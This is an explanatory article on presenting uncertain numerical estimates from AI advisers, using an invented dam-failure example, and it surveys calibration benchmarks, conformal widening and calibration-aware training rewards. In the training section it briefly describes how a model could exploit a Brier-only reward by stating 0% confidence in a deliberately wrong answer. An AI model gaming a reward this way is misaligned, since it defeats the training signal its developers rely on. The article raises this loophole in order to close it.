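# How AI advisers should present highly uncertain numerical estimates to decision-makers

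## Estimates that could be wrong by a factor of ten

Governments, charities and companies often have to act on quantities that nobody knows well, such as the number of deaths a disaster would cause or the cost of saving a life with a new vaccine. For some of these quantities, the realistic range spans a factor of a hundred. Statisticians, risk analysts and psychologists have long studied how advisers should present such estimates to decision-makers. The adviser is now often an AI model. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of how often language models' ranges contain the true value, Qin and Andriushchenko note that people already consult these models for numerical forecasts.

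An official responsible for a valley below a large dam might ask an AI model how many people would die if the dam failed. The model could reply "about 3,000 deaths", or it could give a median estimate of 3,000 with a 90% range of 300 to 30,000. Both replies can come from the same calculation.

The two replies can still lead to different decisions. Suppose the region's hospitals and rescue crews could cope with a disaster of up to 10,000 deaths, and the official must decide whether to pay for a standing agreement with neighbouring regions in case of something worse. An official told only "about 3,000" would probably save the money, because that figure is well under 10,000. The second reply implies, on the usual assumption about the shape of such a range, a chance of roughly one in five that a failure would kill more than 10,000 people, and many officials would pay for the agreement at those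 odds. Here, 10,000 deaths is the decision threshold, the value of the uncertain quantity at which the better choice changes.

The US Bureau of Reclamation, which is responsible for 360 dams and dikes in the western United States, sets a real threshold of this kind in its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022). It multiplies a dam's yearly probability of failure by the number of deaths a failure would cause, and the case for action grows as the product rises above 0.001 deaths a year. For death tolls above 1,000, the threshold is instead a failure probability of one in a million a year. If the invented dam has a two-in-a-million chance of failing each year, it reaches the threshold at 500 deaths, which is inside the model's range. An estimate of 300 deaths would put the dam below the threshold and 3,000 would put it above. If the chance is one in 100,000, the dam reaches the threshold at 100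 deaths, so every estimate in the range puts it above, and the width of the range matters much less to the decision. Even when a dam is above the threshold, a well-founded written case can justify leaving it as it is.

### The terms, on one example

"About 3,000" is a point estimate, the adviser's single best guess. A 90% range is the interval that the adviser believes has a 90% probability of containing the true value. In the dam example, the adviser gives a 5% probability to a toll below 300 and a 5% probability to a toll above 30,000.

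Both replies are based on a distribution, which gives a probability to every possible toll. The median is 3,000, meaning that a toll above 3,000 is as likely as one below it under the model. The mean, which is the average of all possible tolls weighted by their probabilities, is about 8,000 because a few enormous tolls raise it. The mode, the single most likely value, is only about 420. Any of these could be called the "best estimate", so the Bureau of Reclamation's *RCEM* (2015), a guide to estimating deaths from dam failure, tells its teams to state which one they mean and why they chose it.

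A range alone doesn't show how likely each value within it is, either. According to the same Bureau of Reclamation guide, it is not uncommon for teams to treat every toll within their range as equally likely. For a range of 300 to 30,000, this would put the mean at 15,150, with even odds of a higher toll. Under the distribution most analysts would use for a quantity like this, the chance of a toll above 15,150 is about one in eight.

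An estimate has order-of-magnitude uncertainty when the true value could be ten times the estimate or a tenth of it. The model's range runs from 300 to 30,000, with a median of 3,000. This range looks lopsided on an ordinary scale, because the median is 2,700 above the lower bound and 27,000 below the upper bound. It is symmetrical on a log scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, because the median is ten times the lower bound and a tenth of the upper bound.

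The invented range in the dam example spans a factor of 100, which is wider than an engineering team would normally report for a dam it had studied. The Bureau of Reclamation expects the range of fatality rates a team selects to span about a factor of ten. But the invented range is narrower than the record of similar past floods on which the Bureau's guide is based. At one fairly low level of flood severity, with little or no warning, the limits drawn around the recorded fatality rates span about a factor of 1,000.

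The official still needs to know whether to believe the range. That depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove right. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events that follow, so nobody can judge it from a single reply. If the dam failed and 40,000 people died, the model might have been badly calibrated, or this might have been one of the 5% of cases that its range allowed for. Testing calibration requires a series of ranges. If the model gives 90% ranges for 200 quantities and 180 of the true values fall inside, its coverage (the share of ranges that hold the true value) is 90%, as it should be. If only 130 do, coverage is 65% and the model is overconfident. Current models are overconfident, and the best of the 11 that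 Qin and Andriushchenko tested reached 79.1% coverage.

An adviser can achieve high coverage by giving ranges too wide to be useful. One who answered every question about deaths with "between zero and eight billion" would never miss. This is why sharpness, meaning how narrow the stated ranges are, also matters. Gneiting and colleagues give a subtler example, a weather forecaster who ignores today's conditions and always issues the long-run spread of the weather. That forecaster passes the usual check of calibration. An adviser who quoted the historical spread of dam disasters for every dam could pass it too, without knowing anything about the valley in question. Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to calibration.

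### Why the range multiplies and divides

The dam range is based on the lognormal distribution. When many small independent influences add up, their total tends to follow a bell curve, the normal distribution. When they multiply, the logarithm of the result tends to follow the bell curve instead, and the result itself is lognormal, with a long tail of high values. Limpert and Stahel (2011) argue in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution* that multiplied causes are far more common in nature than added ones, and that researchers who write "plus or minus" often describe their data badly. In one of their examples, a study reported insulin in rats' blood as 296 plus or minus 172. Doubling the margin to cover 95% of the animals gives a range of −48 to 640, which includes impossible negative values. The lognormal range is 87 to 753.

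Estimates of death tolls have the same structure. The Bureau of Reclamation estimates flood deaths by multiplying the number of people in the flood's path by the fraction who would die, which it reads from a chart based on the water's depth times its speed. If the estimate is 3,000 but the toll could be as high as 30,000, a "plus or minus" range would have to extend down to −24,000. "Times or divided by ten" gives a range of 300 to 30,000.

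One number describes the width. The log-scale spread, written σ, is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the uncertain quantity. On a bell curve, 5% of the probability lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. The upper bound of the dam range is ten times the median, a distance of ln(10) = 2.303 in logarithms, so

σ = ln(10) / 1.645 = 1.40.

One standard deviation is then a factor of about 4, so under the model the toll has roughly a two-in-three chance of being between 740 and 12,200.

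Logarithms also show how separate uncertainties combine. Suppose 60,000 people live in the flood's path, give or take a factor of 2, and 5% of them would die, give or take a factor of 9, both as 90% ranges. The estimate is then 3,000 deaths. If the two uncertainties are independent, the combined factor is about 10 rather than 18, the product of the two, because both inputs are unlikely to be far too low or far too high at once. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the fatality rate, so even a perfect census of the valley would barely narrow the range.

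The lognormal is still an approximation. It has no upper limit, and with these numbers it assigns a probability of a little under 2% to tolls above 60,000, which is more people than live in the valley. An adviser who knows the maximum possible toll should cut the distribution off there.

### Chance, missing knowledge and the quality of the evidence

Part of a range's width comes from chance. The Bureau of Reclamation's *RCEM* (2014), a volume of worked examples, notes that the weather or the day of the week could change the death toll from a dam failure a good deal, because they affect whether campers are on the river or whether the dam's keeper is due to visit. For one example dam, the estimate is 3 to 25 deaths if a flood overtops it and about 200 to 1,200 if it erodes from within on an ordinary day, mainly because people would get much less warning. The bureau calls a single "point" estimate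 "not appropriate" even for one type of failure.

The rest of the width comes from not knowing facts that somebody could in principle establish, such as how many people live on the valley floor. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty, and they call uncertainty due to chance aleatory. Official figures about the past contain a lot of epistemic uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, cite an estimated fall in British unemployment of 119,000, plus or minus 96,000. The change had already happened, but the statisticians were uncertain of its size because they had surveyed a sample and not the whole country. The distinction matters to the official because paying for a flood map can shrink the part of the range that comes from missing knowledge, but no study can show whether the dam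 would fail at night.

Both parts belong inside the 90% range. The quality of evidence, meaning how good the data and reasoning behind an estimate are, is a separate matter. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019), a review, separates direct uncertainty, which concerns the fact or number itself, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the knowledge behind it. Its clearest example is a criminal trial, where the direct uncertainty is about how likely the accused is to be guilty. Lawyers raise indirect uncertainty in cross-examination when they question whether the forensic expert is competent or had access to the right data.

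For the dam, a range of 300 to 30,000 could come from a detailed flood simulation run over census data or from a language model's rough guess based on other disasters, and the official would see the same two numbers either way. An ideal reasoner would widen the range when the evidence is poor, but even a correctly widened range does not show how far the estimate would move if better information arrived. The official needs to know that before choosing between acting now and commissioning a study. The doubt may also concern whoever built the range. Van der Bles and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. A fair coin lands heads half the time, but if the person who supplied it may be a trickster, the whole model of the coin is in doubt, and that doubt is hard to put into a number.

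Merging the two levels can cause confusion. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same class, "carcinogenic to humans", because it finds the evidence of a link equally convincing for each. Van der Bles and colleagues report considerable public confusion over this scale, which doesn't measure the size of the danger. Guidance for policy writers now tends to keep the levels apart. The *Evidence Communication Rules for Policy (ECR-P) critical appraisal tool*, for example, has separate headings for disclosing uncertainties and stating the quality of the evidence. The Bureau of Reclamation also separates uncertainty, the range in which a best estimate could fall, from confidence, which is high when new information would be unlikely to change the picture. It warns its staff not to treat the two as opposites. Confidence about what to do can be high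 even when the range is very wide, for example when the whole range lies on one side of the threshold.

### When the adviser is an AI

A dam engineer and an AI model might give the official the same range, but only the engineer would have had to defend it beforehand. The Bureau of Reclamation procedure has ten tasks, calls for a team, and ends with a written case for why decision-makers should find the estimate reasonable. A language model can produce a figure in seconds, and it may explain the figure if asked.

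An AI adviser's track record is also harder to inspect than an engineer's. Engineers have a limited record on dam failures. The Bureau of Reclamation relies on roughly 60 past cases spanning a century, none of which involved the rapid flooding of a very large city. Still, an official can ask an engineer about earlier estimates and ask other engineers about this one, while a person using a chat assistant rarely sees how its earlier ranges turned out. Published tests help, but they measure average performance on questions that may be very different from one about a dam.

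AI advisers can give many people the same wrong estimate, and a second model is a weaker check than a second engineer because models tend to make similar mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded) on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions with known outcomes. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If three forecasters are equally accurate, a correlation of 0.77 makes their average only as informative as about 1.2 independent opinions, compared with about 2.1 at a correlation of 0.2. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the human figure comes from earlier work and because forecasters who are unsure about a yes-or-no question all err in the same direction, too low if the event happens and too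 high if it doesn't. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models make similar mistakes.

If a hundred officials consult a hundred engineers, some estimates will be too high and others too low, but if they all consult one model that underestimates by a factor of five, they will all prepare for too small a disaster. Spiro found no sign that models' errors had spread to the forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site. However, the study had little statistical power, and those forecasters were much more accurate than the models. An official with no prior view of dam failures has less basis than they did for rejecting a model's wrong estimate.

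An estimate passes through several steps between the model and the decision. The first is deciding whether to give a number at all. The model then produces a range, which may contain the true value less often than it should, although training can reduce the mismatch. The model or its designers choose whether to lead with the median or the mean, and whether to convey the uncertainty in words, as a range or in a chart. The official interprets the estimate, trusts it more or less because of the range, and adjusts any figure they already had in mind towards it. They may later repeat the estimate to a minister or a journalist, with or without the range.

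## How a model builds a range, and how often it holds the true value

To get a range from a language model, an analyst can ask it for the bounds, ask the same question many times and look at the scatter, read the probabilities the model computes as it writes, or split the question into factors and run a simulation. The choice of method affects how wide the range is, and the same model can give very different death toll ranges for the same dam.

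### Asking for the bounds

The simplest way to get a range from a model is to ask for one. In QuantSightBench, Qin and Andriushchenko asked models for a lower bound, a median and an upper bound, in stated units and at a stated confidence level. GPT-5.4's ranges held the true value 75.3% of the time when the prompt specified 90% ranges, but only 68.2% when it left the level open. Claude Opus 4.6's rate dropped from 73.6% to 67.0%. So an official who asks for "a rough range" will probably get one that is too narrow, and won't know what probability it is meant to represent.

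An analyst can also request a whole distribution. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) had models choose between a normal, a lognormal and a beta distribution (a curve for quantities between 0 and 1), then give either its parameters or five percentiles. For the dam, the lognormal parameters would be μ = ln(3,000) = 8.0 and σ = 1.40. A model can confuse the median with its logarithm. If it writes μ = 30 for a median of 30 dollars, it has put the median at about 10 trillion dollars, and the prompt includes a long warning against this. The same prompt gives 0.2 to 1.0 as typical values of σ. A model that stayed within that range could go no wider than about 580 to 15,500 for the dam, and numbers in a prompt tend to influence a model's answers. When Renda and colleagues varied how they asked GPT-4o and o4-mini for the distribution, accuracy and calibration hardly changed.

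### Asking the same question many times

A model's answer usually varies from one run to the next. An analyst could ask the model for a single best guess a hundred times and use the 5th and 95th percentiles of the answers as a 90% range. This range can miss the true value, because a model can give nearly the same wrong answer every time.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how serious the flaw is. They gave 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate by rough reasoning, to 15 open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered each question about 350 times. They measured errors in powers of ten and split them into three parts:

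error = overall bias + error common to all the model's answers to this question + error of this one answer

Across questions, the common part made up 90.6% of the variance for the median model, and only the remaining 9.4% shows up as scatter. Suppose a model's usual answer to questions like the one about the dam is uncertain by a factor of ten either way. At a 90.6% share, its repeated answers would scatter by a factor of only about 2.1 either way, so the official would see a range of 1,400 to 6,300 instead of 300 to 30,000. If the errors follow a bell curve, 90% ranges built like this would hold the true value about 40% of the time.

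Fortuna and Bertalanič ran small models at a low temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is), which reduces the scatter. A higher temperature would increase it, but there is no reason to expect the increase to match how little the model knows about dams.

Collecting more answers doesn't help much either. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. Letting copies of a model debate reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but did not reduce the error they shared, so a panel of AI agents that had discussed the dam would nearly agree without being any more accurate.

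Asking different models works better because their answers are less correlated (0.59). By the same arithmetic, a range taken across many different models would hold the true value about 83% of the time if the models shared no bias. The real figure would be lower, because all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones.

### Reading the probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the whole answer fits into one token, those probabilities form a distribution over answers. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, therefore used Fermi questions whose answers are whole powers of ten, written as the exponent, so "3" means 1,000. They added up the probabilities of the answers, starting with the most probable, until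 the total passed the target, say 90%. The range ran from the lowest to the highest answer they had included.

When GPT-4o-mini stated its own bounds, its 90% ranges held the true value 63% of the time. This method raised that to 85%, but it also made the ranges wider. On a score that penalizes both width and misses, they did slightly worse at the 90% level but better at 95% and 99%. Epstein and colleagues could try the method only on that model because the other companies' interfaces did not provide enough of the probabilities.

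A number such as 3,000 often takes several tokens, and its order of magnitude may not be settled until the last one, since a first digit of 3 could begin 30 or 30,000. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, avoided this problem for a small model, Llama-2-7B, that was continuing series of numbers. They trained a separate network to predict the percentiles of the numbers the model would write, using its internal state before it wrote anything. In a related test, the network identified the order of magnitude of the model's typical answer more than 90% of the time. This method avoids repeated sampling, but it recovers the spread of the model's own answers, which can be far too small. It also needs access to the model's internals, which people using a commercial chat assistant don't have.

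When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probabilities at the final step are strongly biased towards repeating any answer already stated in the reasoning, as Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. A model could start out unsure whether the death toll is 500 or 20,000, settle on 3,000 in its reasoning, and then assign 3,000 a probability close to 1.

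### Multiplying uncertain factors

An analyst, or a model that can run code, can also split the question into parts. Deaths from the dam's failure equal the number of people in the flood's path, times the share who don't get out in time, times the share of those left behind who die. If the best guesses are 60,000 people, 25% and 20%, the estimate is 3,000 deaths.

Suppose the 90% range for each of the three factors runs from a third of its central estimate to three times that estimate. A computer can draw a random value for each factor from its distribution, multiply the three values, and repeat this 100,000 times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the products are the ends of the 90% range for the death toll.

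When the factors are lognormal and independent, the answer also follows from a short calculation. On a log scale each factor extends ln(3) either side of its median. The logarithms add when the factors multiply, and for independent quantities it is the squares of the spreads that add:

√(3 × ln(3)²) = √3 × ln(3) = 1.90

Converted back from logarithms, this is a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7. The range for the dam is therefore about 450 to 20,000.

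Multiplying 3 × 3 × 3 instead would put the toll anywhere from 110 to 81,000, a factor of 27 either way. That is much too wide for a 90% range, since it would hold the true value 99.6% of the time.

The result depends heavily on the factors being independent, and for a dam they probably aren't. If the dam fails at night, fewer people hear the warning and those the water reaches may be asleep, so both shares rise together. If every pair of factors has a correlation of r on the log scale, the product is uncertain by a factor of 3^√(3 + 6r). This factor is 6.7 at r = 0, 14.7 at r = 0.5, and 27 at r = 1, when the estimates of the factors are always too high or too low together.

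Overconfident inputs also make the simulation's range too narrow. If the model gives each factor a range of three times either way when five would be right, the simulation will understate the uncertainty in the product, which should be about 16 times either way. The range also leaves out any factor that nobody listed, such as a second dam downstream that might also fail. A result from 100,000 runs can therefore look precise even when its range is much too narrow.

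There is only weak evidence that splitting a question into parts makes models more accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each copy of a model its own scaffold for working through the question. The estimates improved, but the improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The stronger argument for splitting the question is that the official can inspect the parts, replace the model's guess about the population with a census figure, and ask an engineer about the death rate.

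### Scoring a range

Coverage alone rewards very wide ranges, so researchers also use a score that penalises width. The usual one is the interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler published in 1972. Qin and Andriushchenko apply it to logarithms, so that questions with large answers don't dominate the average. For a 90% range, the score is

width + 20 × distance by which the true value falls outside the range

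with both measured on the log scale. The second term is zero if the true value is inside. Lower scores are better. With base-10 logarithms, two possible ranges for the dam would score as follows.

| Range | True toll 5,000 | True toll 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 to 30,000 | 2 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 | 16.6 |

The range of 300 to 30,000 spans two powers of ten, so its width adds a penalty of 2. If 60,000 people died, the toll would be twice the upper bound. The base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.301, so the miss would add a penalty of 6.0. The same toll would be six times the upper bound of the narrower range, and the penalty for the miss would be 15.6.

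With a multiplier of 20, a model minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the 90% range it actually believes. Raising the upper bound by a small step on the log scale always adds that step to the penalty for width, but if the true value lies above the bound, it also reduces the penalty for missing by 20 times the step. Raising the bound therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the probability of a higher value exceeds 1 in 20. The best upper bound is the one with 5% of the probability above it, and the same reasoning fixes the lower bound. In general the multiplier is 2/α, where α is the probability left outside the range. A scoring rule is called proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and such a rule can also serve as a reward in training.

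The score reliably identifies the better range only when averaged over many questions. If the dam model's distribution is right, the wide range would score 2.5 on average and the narrow one 3.8. Yet the narrow range would score better about 63% of the time, whenever the toll is moderate. An official who compared two advisers on three or four past estimates could easily prefer the overconfident one.

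### What the tests found

QuantSightBench (April 2026) is the broadest of these tests. Its 1,000 questions are about figures that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's shortfall in the silver supply or the confirmed death toll from the crash of Air India flight AI 171. In the main test, the models could search an archive of about 320,000 older news articles before answering. None of the 11 models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 the lowest, at 61.5%. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company.

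Coverage fell as the quantities grew. For true values between 1 and 10, most models had coverage above 80%. For values over 100,000, most were below 65% and several were below 50%. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble with scale, though questions with large answers may also be harder in other ways.

The models adjusted somewhat to difficulty, giving wider ranges where their estimates were further off. The range held the true value on about 86% of questions where a model made one round of searches and 65% where it made five, most likely because models searched longer on harder questions. A long search is therefore a mild warning sign that the range may miss the true value.

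For a question like the one about the dam, 79% is probably optimistic. A model forecasting the silver deficit can start from last year's figure and estimate how much it might change, but the dam has never failed, so the model has no past figure to start from.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) found far worse coverage. They asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate 400 statistics about health, personality, jobs and pay. The models' 95% ranges held the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. On questions from an American health survey, the median guess for a percentage was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%.

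The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap between the two studies. At least some of Hobor and colleagues' prompts requested a "95% confidence interval". For a survey statistic, that usually means the sampling error, which is about four percentage points either way for 500 people. A model that gave only a typical sampling error would leave out its own uncertainty about the result, which is much larger. Renda and colleagues tried to prevent a similar mix-up by telling models to express uncertainty about the average, not the variation between individuals. An official should likewise ask for a range that covers all the ways the model's estimate could be wrong.

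More reasoning does not reliably improve a model's ranges. In QuantSightBench, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65.4% at low reasoning effort to 72.6% at high effort, while GPT-5.1's barely changed. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit from more reasoning across their models. In their small additional experiment, web search made the already accurate models worse.

#### Fixing the range and asking for the probability

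An official who cares about one threshold can instead ask how likely the toll is to exceed 10,000. LifeEval, a test built by Michael and colleagues, uses a similar kind of question. A model receives a person's sex and current age, estimates the age at death, and states the probability that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the correct probability, so the test can measure the error in each stated probability rather than only count hits and misses.

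On the hardest items, where the guess had to be within one year, the average confidence stated by 11 models was 34.2%, but the actual probability of being right was 9.6%. On the easiest, where the guess could be off by up to 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Confidence changes less than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

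The averages combine models from 2024 and 2025 that differed greatly in calibration. The five that reason before answering stated 53.5% confidence on average across the whole test and were right 54.2% of the time, while the six chat models stated 66.5% and were right 52.8% of the time. The reasoning models' confidence also followed the difficulty much more closely. But life tables are well documented and may have been in the models' training data, so good calibration on lifespans is weak evidence of good calibration on a rare disaster.

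#### Newer models

In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model received an invented story and a table of data, and had to write code to answer questions such as how much irrigation increases soil erosion. GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the tasks with a discrete answer, compared with 72.8% for GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. The two scored about the same on numerical answers, where the scoring penalises ranges that miss the true value.

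The score for numerical answers combines errors in single estimates with penalties on ranges, so a good score doesn't by itself show that a model's ranges contain the true value as often as they should. The models also had data and statistical software, and an official asking about a dam would usually provide neither.

### The "perception tunnel"

An earlier result suggests that models' ranges are too narrow partly because models don't widen them enough when asked for more confidence. In 2025, Epstein and colleagues tested small models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku on FermiEval, a set of Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition. The models' 99% ranges held the true value about 65% of the time. Asking for more confidence hardly changed how often the ranges held the true value. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 63% for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% ranges and 64% for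 99% ranges.

Epstein and colleagues propose that a model behaves as if it had access to only part of its own distribution. They call this the perception tunnel. On each query, the model uses a randomly positioned, continuous slice containing a fixed share β of the probability. It then reports the 5th and 95th percentiles of the slice as if they were those of the whole distribution.

Suppose the model's full distribution for the dam is the one with a 90% range of 300 to 30,000, and β is 0.65. If the slice lies in the middle, the model reports about 960 to 9,400. If it lies at the bottom, the model reports 230 to 4,600, and if it lies at the top, 2,000 to 40,000. Each of these ranges contains 0.9 × 0.65 = 58.5% of the full probability. A 99% range would contain only 64%, because the model cannot report anything outside its slice. This fits the flat coverage in FermiEval. It also fits later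 results from Qin and Andriushchenko, who tested newer models. Those models widened their ranges when asked for more confidence but fell further short of the target at 95% than at 80%.

Under this hypothesis, the analyst can correct the range by asking for a 90% range many times, then taking the 5th percentile of all the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of all the upper bounds. In the example, the lower bounds would be spread evenly between the 3.25th and 38.25th percentiles of the full distribution. The point 5% of the way along that spread is 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5, the percentile the analyst wants. The result is the same for any β, so the analyst doesn't need to know how narrow the tunnel is.

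Epstein and colleagues propose the tunnel as an assumption that would explain the results, but simpler explanations are possible. For example, a small model may not treat "99%" very differently from "90%". The remedy also recovers only the model's own full distribution, which may be too high or too low. If a model's answers share most of their error, as Fortuna and Bertalanič found, combining many ranges from one model will correct only a small part of it.

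### Widening ranges by their track record

Conformal adjustment, also called conformal prediction, skips the question of why a model is overconfident. It measures how far the model's ranges have missed in the past and widens new ones to match. The version that Epstein and colleagues used works like this for 90% ranges on a log scale:

1. Collect questions with known answers, say 99 of them, and get the model's 90% range for each.
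2. For each question, measure how far the true value lies outside the range. If it lies inside, record its distance from the nearer bound as a negative number.
3. Sort the 99 results from lowest to highest and take the 90th. (The rule is to multiply 0.9 by one more than the number of questions, and round up.)
4. Move both bounds of every new range outwards by that amount.

If the 90th result were a factor of 3.2 (half a power of ten), the dam range would widen from 300 to 30,000 to a new range of 95 to 95,000. The official could then cap the upper end at 60,000, the number of people who live in the valley.

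If the new question is like another random draw from the same collection as the 99, the widened range is mathematically guaranteed to have at least a 90% chance of holding the true value. This is because the new question's miss is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, and the range holds the true value if that miss is among the 90 smallest. The guarantee applies even to a poor model, though its ranges will be wider.

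It works well in tests that meet the condition. Epstein and colleagues brought coverage close to the target at every confidence level, and the interval score for 99% ranges fell by more than half. Hobor and colleagues used a variant that multiplies the width of each range, so wide ranges grow by more than narrow ones. This variant brought coverage of most of their models' 95% ranges close to 95%, up from 44% at best.

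The condition, called exchangeability, is that the new question could have swapped places with any of the old ones without changing the odds. *SteelAgent* (2026) describes a system for predicting the strength of steel. When the researchers tested it on a random part of their data that they had held back, the adjusted 90% ranges held the true value 91.0% of the time. Coverage fell when the condition failed, to 83.1% for grades of steel missing from the calibration data and to about 38% (52.4 percentage points below the target) for steel from a source that was missing altogether. These ranges came from a conventional statistical model, but the guarantee depends on the same condition when the ranges come from a language model.

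An analyst could calibrate a model's ranges on salaries, school competition questions or news forecasts, but these differ greatly from a dam failure, and the adjustment learned from them may not suit a flood. Past dam disasters are closer, but there are few of them, and their death tolls may be in the model's training data. If so, its ranges for those disasters would miss by less than its range for a dam that has not yet failed, and the adjustment would be too small.

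Statisticians can sometimes correct for a mismatch between old and new questions by giving more weight to the old questions that most resemble the new one. According to *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025), the weights depend on how much more common each kind of question is in the new setting than in the old. If a question will be asked only once, there is no set of new questions in which to count how common each kind is.

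Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all questions. Ranges could hold the true value 98% of the time for small quantities and 70% for large ones and still meet a 90% target overall. Since ranges in QuantSightBench held the true value less often as quantities grew, applying the same adjustment to every question would probably leave the ranges for the largest disasters too narrow.

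The calibration can also go out of date. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) lists changes to the model service among the things that can invalidate the guarantee. A company may update the model behind a chat assistant at any time, and an adjustment measured on the old version may be wrong for the new one.

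## Training models and people to give calibrated estimates

Widening a model's range afterwards leaves the model as overconfident as before. A developer can also train the model to state its uncertainty accurately, and psychologists have long tried to train people to do the same. In both cases, the trainee answers many questions, states a confidence each time and receives a score, so the questions must have known answers.

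### Why rewarding correct answers teaches confident guessing

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A correct answer usually scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a lucky guess therefore scores the same as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. The model gets the highest score by always answering, and it gains nothing by expressing doubt.

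Suppose a training question asks whether a flood killed more than 10,000 people, and the model's evidence supports a probability of 20%. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none, answering "no" earns 0.8 points on average, whether the model adds "I'm 80% sure" or "I'm certain".

A proper scoring rule makes the stated probability count. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability q and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the event's real probability is p, the expected penalty is

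p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p. The log score works similarly. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened, and the expected penalty is again lowest at q = p. For the flood question, where p is 20%, the expected penalties are:

| Stated probability | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
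|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.200 | infinite |
| 5% | 0.183 | 0.640 |
| 20% | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 |

The scoring program needs only the outcomes, not p. Over thousands of questions, honest answers receive the smallest total penalty.

### Rewarding calibration and correctness together

A model trained on the Brier penalty alone could exploit a loophole. It could give an answer that is certainly wrong, state 0% confidence in it, and receive no penalty at all. Damani and colleagues closed the loophole by adding the usual point for a correct answer:

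reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. A correct answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.04 at 20%.

If the answer has a probability p of being correct and the model reports p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the reward also favors the answer most likely to be correct. The log score would not work here without a limit on its penalty, because an answer with even odds of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn 0.

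Damani and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. For each question, the model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Each of the 20,000 training questions required facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed.

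The measure was expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were correct. An error of 0.03 is an average gap of three percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
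| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model in the middle row scored as it would have if it had claimed complete certainty about everything. Its calibration error equaled its error rate, which was 37% on the trained task and 46% on the other tasks. The calibration reward removed nearly all of this overconfidence on the trained task and about half of it on the others, with almost no loss of accuracy.

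Prompting improved calibration much less than training did. When Damani and colleagues told the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on the trained task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The calibration-trained model reached 0.09 even without the analysis. An official who adds "think carefully about how sure you are" to a question about the dam should therefore expect only a small improvement.

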